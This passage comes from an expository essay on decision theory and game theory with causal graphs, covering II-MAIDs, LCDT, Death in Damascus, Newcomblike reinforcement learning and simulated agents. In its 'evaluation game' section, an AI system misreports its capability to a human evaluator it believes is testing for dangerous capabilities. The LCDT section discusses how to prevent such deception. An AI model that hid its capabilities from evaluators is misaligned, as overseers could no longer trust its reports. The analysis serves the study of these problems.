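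Foxabbott and colleagues show that II-MAIDs are equivalent to incomplete-information games in extensive form, which use trees of possible moves instead of graphs. The proof translates each MAID in the set into a tree and keeps the agents' beliefs unchanged. Every policy then has a matching strategy from which each agent expects the same payoff. An II-MAID therefore has a Nash equilibrium if the set and its variables are finite and the agents have perfect recall. The equivalence holds for the stage at which agents already have their beliefs. Without a common prior, there is no distribution from which chance could draw those beliefs at an earlier stage.

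The II-MAID as a whole is no longer a graphical model, because it is a set of MAIDs with no graph joining them together. No single factorisation covers both the actual events and everyone's beliefs, and no arrow shows how one agent's beliefs would respond to a change in another's. An analyst can still intervene on an event inside one of the MAIDs, but to predict what would happen if somebody corrected an agent's mistake, the analyst has to specify the new beliefs by hand.

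### The evaluation game

Foxabbott and colleagues illustrate II-MAIDs with a human who is testing an AI system and must decide whether to deploy it. The system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system knows its capability and reports it as high or low, truthfully or not. The human wants to know whether the system is honest, but the system believes the human is testing for dangerous capabilities.

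| | The actual game | The game the AI system believes in |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees before deciding | The capability and the report | Only the report |
| Human's payoff for deploying | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if the capability is low, −5 if it is high |
| Human's payoff for not deploying | 0 | 0 |
| System's payoff | 1 if the human deploys it, −1 if not | The same |

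Two subjective MAIDs, R and B, are enough to represent the whole belief hierarchy. R describes the real situation, and B describes the one the system believes is real. In R, the human is certain of R and the system is certain of B. In B, both are certain of B. So the human knows that the system is mistaken, while the system thinks B is common knowledge.

If both agents understood the actual game, the human could deploy the system exactly when its report was true, and the system would then report truthfully. Those policies form an equilibrium, and each agent gets 1. In the game the system believes it is playing, one equilibrium is for the system always to report low capability and for the human to deploy it exactly when it reports low capability. Since the report is always the same, the human learns nothing from it, and deploying gives the human an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, which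 is better than the 0 from not deploying.

Given the two agents' actual beliefs, we would expect the system to always report low capability and the human to deploy it only when the report is true. The system then gets 1 when its capability is low and −1 when it is high, for an average of 0.8, and the human averages 0.9. An analyst who used either graph alone would make the wrong prediction, because this pair of policies is not an equilibrium of either game. In the actual game, the system could get 1 by always telling the truth. In the game the system believes in, the human can't see the capability and so can't follow this policy.

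A common prior cannot produce these beliefs. If p is such a prior, then averaging any agent's beliefs over p has to give p back:

p(S′) = Σ p(S) × Pᵢ(S′ | S), summed over all S

The system gives R probability zero in both situations, so the formula makes p(R) = p(R) × 0 + p(B) × 0 = 0. But R is the actual situation and the human is certain of it, and no evidence can raise a probability from zero to one. Foxabbott and colleagues quote a textbook by Maschler, Solan and Zamir for the result that situations with a common prior have measure zero among all possible ones. This shows how strict the requirement is mathematically, but not how often it fails for people who learn from the same evidence.

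### Expecting others to act irrationally

An II-MAID has Nash equilibria, but they allow strange behaviour. The human's policy must specify what the human would do in B as well as in R. Since the human is certain of R, their behaviour in B doesn't affect the payoff they expect, so any behaviour there counts as a best response. For example, the policy could be to deploy only truthful systems in R but toss a coin in B.

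The system believes in B, so it expects the coin toss and an average payoff of 0 whatever it reports. Always reporting low capability is then a best response, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. But the system believes that the human believes in B too, where always deploying would give the human 0.4 and tossing a coin only 0.2. It therefore expects the human to act irrationally, for no reason. Telling the truth or always claiming high capability would be an equally good response to the coin toss, so Nash equilibrium doesn't predict what the system will report.

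To exclude this, Foxabbott and colleagues define II-MAIDs of finite depth. At depth 0, an agent treats all other agents' policies as fixed and faces an ordinary decision problem. At depth k, agents have beliefs about situations of depth k − 1 or less. To find a recursive best response, one solves the deepest problems, replaces those agents' beliefs with the policies found, and repeats this k times until every agent in the actual game has a policy.

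For the evaluation game they use depth 3, and suppose the system thinks that the human expects it to tell the truth:

| Step | Who decides | Policy expected from the other | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human, as the system imagines it | The system reports truthfully | Deploy only after a report of low capability |
| 2 | The AI system | The human follows step 1 | Always report low capability |
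| 3 | The actual human | The system follows step 2 | Deploy only if the report is true |

This gives the behaviour we expected, without the coin toss. But the answer depends on the assumption at the bottom. Suppose the imagined human expects random reports instead. Reports would then carry no information, so the human would expect 0.4 from deploying after either report and would always deploy. The system would expect 1 whatever it reported, so it would have no reason to hide a high capability.

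Foxabbott and colleagues say that their solution respects common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, and so on. That seems too strong for this example. The system thinks the human expects it to tell the truth regardless of its interests, so it doesn't think the human regards it as rational. Each agent responds sensibly to what it expects, until the chain of beliefs reaches an agent whose behaviour the modeller has specified. The original II-MAID could express the system's belief that B is common knowledge, but the finite version has to cut that belief off after finitely many levels.

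Reasoning to a greater depth doesn't always help. In rock-paper-scissors, every extra step changes the recommended move, so the best depth depends on how deeply the opponent reasons. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi warn that an agent with a limited depth may fail to predict a more sophisticated one. Removing the limit doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that was optimal against everyone would have to model others who were modelling it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the impossibility of such an agent to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem.

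### An agent that ignores its influence on others

The AI system in the evaluation game hides its capability because it expects its report to affect the human's decision. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes to prevent deception by removing that expectation. An agent that follows LCDT, or "lonely CDT", cuts the last arrow on every path from its current decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions, then uses the causal graph in the usual way. It replaces the lost dependence with a fixed prior about its own action, so the probabilities of those other decisions stay the same whatever it chooses now.

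This goes further than depth 0, where the other agents' policies are fixed but can still respond to what the agent does. At depth 0, the umbrella seller knows that a lower price brings more buyers, and he earns an average of 3.90 euros per passer-by. Under LCDT, he would use his old pricing habits to estimate the chance of a sale as 0.66 in the rain and 0.26 on dry days, whatever price he now asked. He would therefore always ask the high price, expecting to earn an average of 4.60 euros but actually earning 3.50.

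In the evaluation game, an LCDT system would see no benefit in either lying or telling the truth. As noted in the proposal, such an agent couldn't ask a person to open a door, since it wouldn't expect the request to make any difference. LCDT also depends on labels that show which variables are agents' decisions. If the graph describes a person as a mechanism with no labelled decision, LCDT has no link to cut, and the agent may deceive that person.

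Critics have objected that an LCDT agent could influence almost nothing, because nearly every act in the real world changes what some other agent can do. If the LCDT agent burns a person's kite, it has to believe that the person is as likely as before to go on flying it. It must then conclude either that the fire did nothing or that the person is flying a kite that no longer exists.

Defenders of LCDT accept the contradiction because it arises only at the moment of decision and doesn't stop the agent from learning an accurate model at other times. They would use LCDT mainly for tasks such as imitating a person, where the agent has to predict somebody's decision without affecting it. The cut may do little harm in such tasks, but it would do more in ordinary dealings with people, because an agent that ignores its effect on others also ignores any harm it does through them.

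### Certainty about one's own beliefs

In an II-MAID, an agent can be wrong about the game and about the other agents' payoffs and beliefs, but the coherence condition requires it to be correct and certain about its own beliefs. For example, the AI system can't think there is a 1% chance that it really believes the human is testing its honesty. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework implicitly makes the same assumption. Gal and Pfeffer's networks are a little more permissive, because an agent can be uncertain which block it will use for its own decision.

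The condition is natural if an agent's beliefs are whatever it consults when it chooses. But it also means that in an II-MAID, nobody can know an agent's beliefs better than the agent does.

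## What if one agent knows another better than that agent knows itself?

People often act on motives they don't notice, and an observer who has studied them may predict their choices better than they can. A causal graph can represent this well if the observer responds only to the hidden motives. Representing the situation becomes difficult when the observer can also foresee what the agent will do after learning about those motives.

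### A casino that studies its customers

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a casino with two new slot machines. The casino has found that two things together determine which machine a gambler plays: whether he is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. Each is true half the time, independently of the other. The gamblers don't know that these things sway them. Sensors detect whether a player is drunk, and the casino sets the chances of winning accordingly:

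| Gambler | Lights | Machine he is inclined to play | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Off | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a win rate of 30%, which an inspector checks by assigning players to machines at random. These players win 30% of the time on either machine, so the casino passes. For each machine, Pr(win | machine) is 0.15 and Pr(win | do(machine)) is 0.30, so neither kind of data gives a gambler a reason to prefer one machine.

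He can do better by treating his inclination as evidence. If he notices that he is about to play machine 1, he must be either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking. Machine 2 would then pay out with probability 0.50 or 0.40, for an average of 0.45. The same reasoning applies if he is about to play machine 2, so he wins 45% of the time by always playing the machine he wasn't going to play.

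To represent this in a causal graph, we add a variable I for the inclination. The hidden traits influence both I and the payout, and I normally determines the choice. Intervening on the choice removes the arrow from I to the choice, but the gambler can still observe I and choose using Pr(win | do(choice), I). In simulations of 1,000 plays, learning programs that ignored the inclination won about 150 fewer times than the best possible player, consistent with the gap between 0.45 and 0.30. Programs that treated the inclination as an observation won about 11 fewer times, or about 1 fewer if they also began with records of how ordinary gamblers had fared.

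Introspection helps the gambler only if he notices his inclination after he has settled on a machine but before he plays. It also works only because the machines respond to his drunkenness and the lights. If a casino could foresee his final choice, it could make that machine pay badly, and introspection wouldn't help him.

### Using instincts in a game

*Counterfactual Rationality* (Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim, 2025) extends this idea to games. Its two prisoners face an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma on average. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −1.9 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets −0.5 and the other gets −7. But the payoffs on a given day also depend on hidden circumstances, such as the mood of the police. These circumstances are favourable to each prisoner with probability 0.4 and also influence the prisoner's instincts.

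In one version, both prisoners have sound instincts: they feel like cooperating when circumstances are favourable and defecting when they are not. If both follow these instincts, each gets an average of 0. In the other, their instincts are reversed, and following them gives each about −2.4. The ordinary payoff table averages over the circumstances and is identical in both versions, so the prisoners can't tell from it whether to trust their instincts.

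With bad instincts, one prisoner's average payoffs are:

| | Partner follows instinct | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner opposes instinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Follow instinct** | −2.4 | −1.2 | −8.9 | −7.7 |
| **Cooperate** | −2.6 | −1.0 | −7.0 | −5.3 |
| **Defect** | 0 | −0.5 | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| **Oppose instinct** | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

If both prisoners oppose their instincts, each gets 0, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. That is better than the −1.9 each gets from mutual defection, the only equilibrium when they ignore their instincts.

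Noticing one's own instincts can also leave a player worse off. In another game from Maiti and colleagues, the first player gets 0 if he can only follow his instinct or choose a fixed act, because the second player then does best by following her own instinct. If he can also oppose his instinct, doing so is better for him whatever she does. She foresees this and stops following her instinct, and both end up with −1. He would be better off if he couldn't notice his instinct and she knew that he couldn't. Maiti and colleagues therefore add an earlier stage in which each player chooses which kinds of strategy to consider.

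A game theorist might say that an instinct is just private information, like Harsanyi's types. Maiti and colleagues accept that one can write their games as ordinary payoff tables, but argue that nobody could fill in the tables without a causal model of how instincts and circumstances are connected. This is a good reason to use the causal model to set up the game, though the players then reason in a familiar way.

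Maiti and Bareinboim (2026), in *Sequential Causal Games*, repeat the dilemma over many rounds. One player follows sound instincts, and the other plays tit-for-tat, copying its partner's last move. The instinctive player averages −0.08 per round and the tit-for-tat player −3.56. Both cooperate in about 40% of rounds, but the tit-for-tat player's moves reflect the previous round's circumstances, which no longer hold.

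Thumm (2026), in *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games*, looked for similar gains in games where a leader moves first and a follower responds. He found none in 50 randomly generated games or in another 50 runs of games designed to favour instinct. He argues that this is because the follower responds to the leader's act, regardless of whether instinct or calculation produced it. Good instincts pick the act that calculation would have picked, and a rational leader overrules bad ones, so solving the game backwards from the follower's best response removes any advantage.

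Thumm considers the objection that his argument is circular, since he assumes rational responses and then finds that they leave nothing for instinct to add. He replies that this is the point, because any equilibrium based on mutual best responses has the same limitation. But the prisoners who oppose their instincts are also making best responses, and they gain because their instincts carry information about the circumstances that they couldn't have calculated. Thumm's explanation covers instincts that are only another route to the same act, and doesn't rule out gains from informative ones.

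### When an act stops being news

An agent's knowledge of its own inclination also changes what its act is evidence of. Eells's tickle defence, an attempt to reconcile EDT with CDT, depends on this. The name comes from a thought experiment in which the player of Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in his little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once he has felt the tickle, he learns nothing more about the money from his choice.

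The same thing happens to Cheryl if her potassium deficiency makes her eat bananas only by giving her a craving she can feel. Suppose 90% of people with the deficiency have the craving, 10% of people without it do, and almost everyone eats a banana exactly when they crave one. If Cheryl feels the craving, the probability that she has the deficiency is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The probability of a migraine is then about 0.65 whether or not she eats. Under EDT, eating now scores about −12.1 and abstaining about −13.1, so she should eat, as she should under CDT. If she feels no craving, the scores are about −1.4 and −2.4, so she should still eat.

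Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the general argument. Let C be the common cause, A the act, S the state of the world that matters to the agent, and T a complete description of her beliefs and desires. Eells holds that C can affect her act only through T:

Pr(A | T, C) = Pr(A | T, not C)

Independence works in both directions, so for an agent who knows T, the act is no longer evidence about C. It is then no longer evidence about S either:

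Pr(S | A, T) = Pr(S | T)

EDT now uses the same probabilities as CDT. On this view, an act is evidence about its hidden causes only for an agent who doesn't fully know her own mind.

The argument works only if C affects the agent's beliefs and desires but not the way she decides. Eells assumed that any effect on the way she decides would be too small to matter. The agent must also know all her beliefs and desires, which few people do. Even if she did, she might not have worked out what they would lead her to choose, and until then her choice would be news to her, as Andy's was in the story about his copy.

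The philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested that deliberation itself supplies the missing self-knowledge. In his model, an agent has a probability for each of her own acts. As she deliberates, the probability of an act A₂ changes in proportion to its advantage over the alternative A₁:

dPr(A₂)/dt ∝ EU(A₂) − EU(A₁)

Each change gives her new evidence about what a predictor would have foreseen, so she recalculates the expected utilities and continues deliberating. According to Khan, an EDT agent who starts out undecided in Newcomb's problem ends up likely to take one box but with some probability of taking both. Simon Huttegger revised the model so that, during deliberation, the probability of a full box given one act moves towards its probability given the other. Eventually the act provides no evidence about whether the box is full, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

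Huttegger allows for an exception when the agent thinks the predictor knows more about his decision-making than he does. The agent then cannot discover some causes of his choice however long he deliberates, so his act remains evidence about the prediction. Huttegger considers such cases less natural for decision theory, but a reliable predictor facing an ordinary person is one of them.

Some machine-learning systems misinterpret their own actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learns to predict the actions of expert traders who know whether a stock is about to rise. The model lacks their information, but it learns that the stock rises after they buy and falls after they sell. When someone uses the model to trade, it treats its own purchase as a sign that the stock will rise and its own sale as a sign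 that the stock will fall, so it predicts a profit either way.

A system can also be wrong about its own future acts. Douglas and colleagues describe a card game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and then acts as it predicts a winner would. It starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, because few random players who start with a diamond go on to play two more. But after a first diamond, the model would always play two more. If it is repeatedly retrained on its own games, its probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind removes both problems in the limit.

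### Death in Damascus

Self-knowledge helped the gambler because the casino responded only to his hidden traits. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous in decision theory, the other agent foresees the final choice. A traveller in Damascus meets Death, who tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen the city where he expects her to be, and his predictions are nearly always right. In Khan's version, survival is worth 10 and the journey costs 1:

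| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | 0 | 10 |
| **Flee** | 9 | −1 |

Suppose Death is right 99% of the time, and let p be the probability she gives to fleeing. The probability that Death is in Aleppo is then

q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p

CDT treats Death's location as fixed, so it scores staying at 10q and fleeing at 9(1 − q) − q = 9 − 10q.

| Probability that she will flee | CDT's score for staying | CDT's score for fleeing |
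|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.449 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 9.9 | −0.9 |

The more inclined she is to stay in Damascus, the more likely Death is to be there, so fleeing looks better. The reverse happens as she becomes more inclined to flee. Going against her inclination, as the gambler does, doesn't help her, because Death foresees that too.

EDT avoids this difficulty. It values staying at 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and fleeing at 0.01 × 9 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.9, so it recommends staying. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) also recommends staying in a version where fleeing costs $1,000, because the traveller would lose the money without saving her life.

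If a CDT agent adjusts her probabilities in small steps, as in Skyrms's model, she ends up with a probability of 0.449 of fleeing. Both acts then score 4.5, and further thought gives her no reason to lean either way. This is a deliberational equilibrium. (Khan gives 0.474, which would be about right if dying in Aleppo were no worse than dying in Damascus.)

Khan shows that self-knowledge need not bring EDT to the same answer, although it brought EDT into line with CDT in Huttegger's model of Newcomb's problem. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and y the probability that he is there if she flees. EDT scores staying at 10x and fleeing at 9 − 10y, so staying is better whenever x + y is more than 0.9. At the start, x is 0.01 and y is 0.99, so their sum is 1. If they move towards each other at the same rate, the sum stays at 1 until both reach 0.5, and she becomes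 certain to stay. If only y moves, and falls to 0.01, the sum drops below 0.9 and she becomes certain to flee. Her choice therefore depends on how x and y change as her act stops being evidence, and she would reach 0.449 only if they changed in a very particular way. In Newcomb's problem, she would end up two-boxing however the probabilities changed as her act stopped being evidence.

### Decisions that undermine themselves

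Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, proposed that agents should choose only ratifiable options. An option is ratifiable if, on the assumption that the agent has decided on it, no alternative has a higher expected utility:

E[U | do(a), decided on a] ≥ E[U | do(b), decided on a], for every alternative b

The definition separates the decision from the act, since someone could decide to stay and then flee at the last moment. Once the traveller has decided to stay, fleeing scores higher (8.9 against 0.1), and once she has decided to flee, staying scores higher (9.9 against −0.9), so neither option is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, a player who has decided on one box expects $990,000 from taking it and $991,000 from taking both, so only two-boxing is ratifiable.

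Andy Egan used cases with no ratifiable act as counterexamples to CDT. In one, a woman can shoot a tyrant. About 30% of people in her position have a brain lesion that makes them likely to shoot but also causes them to miss. Let killing the tyrant be worth 10, missing −10 and doing nothing 0. At first, shooting scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so CDT seems to recommend it. But suppose that 70% of people with the lesion shoot and only 10% of the others do. If she decides to shoot, the probability that she has the lesion rises to 0.75, and the score falls to −5.

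Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, replies that Egan makes the agent decide too early. CDT, properly applied, requires her to first use all her evidence about the effects of her acts, including her own leanings. If she does, she reaches an equilibrium where she is 60% likely to shoot. The probability of the lesion is then 0.5, and shooting and doing nothing both score 0. Joyce holds that either act is then permissible, even if she knows she will regret it.

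Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, gives regret more weight, holding that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. Once the traveller has decided on either city, she wishes she had chosen the other, so she can satisfy this rule only with a mixed decision, in which fleeing has a probability of 0.449. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases the argument for a mixed decision relies on miscalculated expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

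It is also unclear how the traveller could carry out a mixed decision. If she has a die whose roll Death can't foresee, Death can no longer be right 99% of the time, which changes the problem. Without such a die, the 0.449 probability of fleeing only measures her indecision. The blog post *Dicing with death* points out that something other than deliberation must then break the tie. Death could presumably foresee that too. If he remains 99% accurate, travellers who flee with probability 0.449 average about −0.35, although each expected 4.5, while travellers who stay average 0.1.

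### Learning in a world that responds to one's policy

An agent may not escape this problem by learning from how its choices turn out. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that learn by trial and error in environments where rewards depend on the program's policy as well as its acts. In one example, a self-driving car picks a cautious or an aggressive style at random each day of a trial. Cautious driving might do well in the trial because other drivers don't know that day's style. But once people learn that all such cars are cautious, they cut in front of them, which the trial would not have shown.

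The programs estimate the average reward for each act and mostly choose the one with the highest estimate. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a program takes one box with probability p, and the predictor fills the box with the same probability. One-boxing then brings 10p on average, and two-boxing brings 10p + 5. Two-boxing looks better at every p, so the program takes two boxes more and more often and ends up with 5, although it would get 10 if it always took one box.

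Bell and colleagues prove that if a program of this kind keeps trying every act and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. Such a policy can still be a poor one. Suppose the program plays a coordination game against an opponent with the same policy, where both get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, but the last brings an average of only 2/3.

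The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the program's probabilities but not its individual choices. If it could predict each choice with a fixed accuracy, the opaque box would usually be full when the program took only that box, and the program would learn to take only that box.

Some programs never settle on a policy. In a version of Death in Damascus where fleeing is free, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5. A program that always picks the city with the higher estimated reward, apart from occasional experiments, can't settle on this policy because it never mixes evenly. Its choice at any given time is almost certain, so Death is nearly always waiting in the city it picks, and the program's average reward is close to 0.

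Programs that choose better acts only somewhat more often than worse ones can do well. When Bell and colleagues raised the payoff for meeting Death in Aleppo to 5, such programs usually learned the best policy, choosing Aleppo two-thirds of the time, if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts where these programs almost surely never settle. The programs also kept switching between moves in simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that played each move with the same probability as they did, where a loss lowered the payoff ten times as much as a win raised it. Bell and colleagues suspect that this switching never stops but have not proved it.

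Bell and colleagues mention learning the value of whole policies as a possible remedy, though it is unknown whether this is practical. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent designed for such environments, but only on small problems. An agent that compares policies also has to consider what it would do in situations that haven't arisen. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) test this in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, using environments that can simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behaviour. They argue that an agent can do well across many such environments only if it reflects on itself.

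### Can a deliberating agent predict her own choice?

The traveller's calculation began with p, the probability that she would flee. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn denied that an agent can have a probability for an act while she is deciding whether to do it. They did not object to her having probabilities for other people's acts, or for her own acts next year.

In one of his arguments, Levi considers an agent who is certain that she will choose rationally and knows which option is best. She must give every other option probability zero. But she can't regard an act as open to her if she is certain that she won't do it, so she would have only one option left and no use for principles of rational choice.

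Levi and Spohn also argued from betting. We often measure someone's probability for an event by the price she would pay for a bet on it. Suppose a woman values tea 10 cents more than coffee. She would pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if she orders tea, because she can then order it. She would also pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she orders coffee, since the prize would make up for the worse drink. If these prices measured her probabilities for the two orders, the probabilities would add up to 1.9, which is impossible because she will order only one drink. The prices reflect her preferences and her ability to choose, rather than what she expects to order.

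James Joyce, Alan Hájek and Arif Ahmed are among those who reject this conclusion. The betting argument shows that bets are a bad way to measure beliefs about one's present act, but not that the beliefs don't exist. A surgeon can affect whether she wins a bet on her patient's recovery, yet she still has an opinion about how likely recovery is. People rely on predictions of their own behaviour all the time, for instance when they buy a train ticket for tomorrow. It would be strange if the traveller could assign a probability to fleeing the night before she decides and again the day after, but not while she is deciding. Joyce accepts that such beliefs are unusual, because confidence that one will do something helps to make it true.

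Levi's argument is harder to dismiss, but it applies to an agent who already knows which option is best. The traveller doesn't know this, and she could be 80% confident that she will stay while still regarding both cities as open to her. But she doesn't have to keep that figure, whatever the evidence about her past behaviour, because she can change it by making up her mind.

The dispute matters more in Death in Damascus than in Newcomb's problem. Under CDT, two-boxing is better whatever the probability that the box is full, so the player doesn't need a probability for her own act. The traveller's best act under CDT depends on where Death probably is, which she worked out from p. If Levi and Spohn are right, she needs another basis for estimating where Death is, such as a record of where Death has gone before, and she can't use deliberational equilibrium. EDT is less affected because it uses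 the probability that Death is in each city if she stays and if she flees, and those probabilities follow from Death's accuracy.

Death can calculate how likely the traveller is to flee, because his graph has arrows into her decision from her habits, her fears and everything else that helps him to predict her. In her own graph, the decision is left open for her to make, as in an influence diagram. She may know all the facts that Death uses, but she can't treat her decision as settled while she is still making it. According to Levi and Spohn, she must leave out the arrows that Death includes. Their critics would let her include them, but the probability she gets from them can change as soon as she acts on it.

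A MAID that includes both agents leaves both of their decisions unspecified. Suppose Death wants only to be in the same city as the traveller. In the only Nash equilibrium, she flees half the time, Death goes to Aleppo 45% of the time, and he finds her only half the time. Death loses the 99% accuracy that defined the problem because he knows her policy but not whether she will flee. A mechanised graph could preserve his accuracy with an arrow from her decision rule to his forecast, as long as the rule determines what she does. But that graph shows the problem as an onlooker sees it, whereas the traveller still has to choose her rule.

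## How should an agent reason if it may be a simulation run by another agent?

The traveller in Damascus doesn't know what she will do, but she knows which decision is hers. Andy doesn't know even that, because the experimenters copied his mind before he played Newcomb's problem, and he can't tell whether he is the original or the copy. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several indistinguishable instances or positions is one's own. It can remain even if Andy knows everything else about the situation, including the complete causal graph and every probability in it.

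### Two decisions under one rule

Suppose the predictor runs an exact simulation of the player and fills the opaque box if the simulated player takes one box. The graph then contains two decisions. The simulated decision S determines the contents of the box, B, and the real decision R determines which boxes the real player takes home. Both follow the same decision rule, D̃. If U is the real player's winnings, the probabilities factorise as

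Pr(D̃, S, B, R, U) = Pr(D̃) × Pr(S | D̃) × Pr(R | D̃) × Pr(B | S) × Pr(U | B, R)

An onlooker can intervene on either decision. Changing S from two boxes to one adds $1,000,000 to the real player's winnings, and changing R from two boxes to one subtracts $1,000. But under CDT, the player must compare the effects of her own act, and do(my act = one box) is undefined in this graph until we know whether "my act" is S or R. Adding more variables won't help, because the player isn't missing the value of any variable.

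She can still assign a probability p to being the simulation. If she wants the real player to win as much as possible, CDT values one-boxing above two-boxing by

p × $1,000,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever p is more than 1/1001. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) work through the case where p is one half, in which the difference is $499,500. The dominance argument for two-boxing assumes that the contents of the box are already settled, which is false if she is the simulation.

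FDT also recommends one box, but for a different reason. An FDT agent chooses as if setting S and R together, so she values one-boxing at $999,000 more than two-boxing. Cooper and colleagues point out that a CDT agent who may be a simulation influences either the forecast or the real choice, but never both.

Radford Neal gives an early version of the argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He also answers the argument about the friend who can see into the opaque box. If the player is a simulation, the friend may not be there. If the friend is there and understands the situation, he will advise taking one box.

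### Does the predictor have to run a simulation?

Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that a reliable predictor in Newcomb's problem would need a model of the player so detailed that it amounted to another copy of her. This is because she could base her choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name had an odd number of letters.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, agrees about nearly perfect prediction, which he thinks may be beyond any possible technology. But a weak predictor is enough to make EDT and CDT disagree, and it could rely on statistics about people's ages, their grades and a short examination. Such a predictor simulates nobody, so Neal recommends taking both boxes. He concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version of the problem, once we know how the predictor works.

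However, the threshold of 1/1001 is so low that a slight suspicion is enough to change CDT's advice. Suppose a player thinks the predictor has a 1% chance of simulating her, and that otherwise its forecast doesn't depend on her choice. Her probability of being the simulation is then between 0.5% and 1%, depending on how she counts the instances, so CDT recommends taking one box. Neal's advice about ordinary predictors therefore applies only to a player who is almost certain that her predictor is ordinary.

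Cooper and colleagues suggest that a literal simulation may not be necessary. If behavior alone makes something an instance of the player, she might identify with any prediction that is sure to match her act. I think this stretches the idea too far. A slip of paper with "one box" written on it may also match her act, but it doesn't deliberate, so a player who is deliberating can hardly suppose that she might be it.

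Even a detailed simulation might not make the player doubt that she is real. Neal relies on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of. A player who rejects this view might reason that no simulation is conscious but she is, so she must be the real player. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, reply that this argument doesn't help a computer program. A program's only contact with its surroundings is its input, and whoever simulates it can supply the same input.

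### What does a simulated player want?

The calculation also assumed that a simulated player cares about the real player's winnings. Neal suggests that the simulated player might sympathize with the real one, or might already have planned to give the money to charity. If she cares only about money she will spend herself, she gains nothing from filling the real box. Kovarik and colleagues avoid the problem by considering programs designed to get results in the real world.

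Uncertainty about which instance one is therefore doesn't by itself change CDT's advice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between two exact copies, both are real and each has its own payoff. A player who can't tell which copy she is still gets 1 more by defecting, whichever one she is, so CDT still recommends defection. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends taking one box because both instances want the same payoff and the simulated one has far more influence over it.

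A causalist can also object that the simulation changes the problem, since the player no longer knows that the predictor has finished. Neal acknowledges the objection but thinks anyone who wants a nearly perfect predictor has to accept the simulation that comes with it.

### Counting the instances

If the predictor always runs exactly one simulation, the player would naturally set p at one half. The right value is less obvious when the predictor may not run a simulation. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that first tosses a coin. On tails, it simulates the player and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. On heads, it fills the box at random, so its forecasts are right 75% of the time overall.

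The player has the same problem as Sleeping Beauty, whom the philosopher Adam Elga introduced in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

"Halfers" answer one half, since she was certain to wake at least once and has learned nothing about the coin. "Thirders" answer one third, because over many repetitions of the experiment, only a third of her wakings would follow heads. Similarly, a halfer playing against the coin-tossing predictor gives probability 1/2 to tails and splits it between the real player and the simulation, so p is 1/4. A thirder gives equal probability to the three instances, so p is 1/3. Both numbers are far above 1/1001, so the choice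 between them doesn't matter for the usual sums, but it does when the two prizes are closer in size.

### The absent-minded driver

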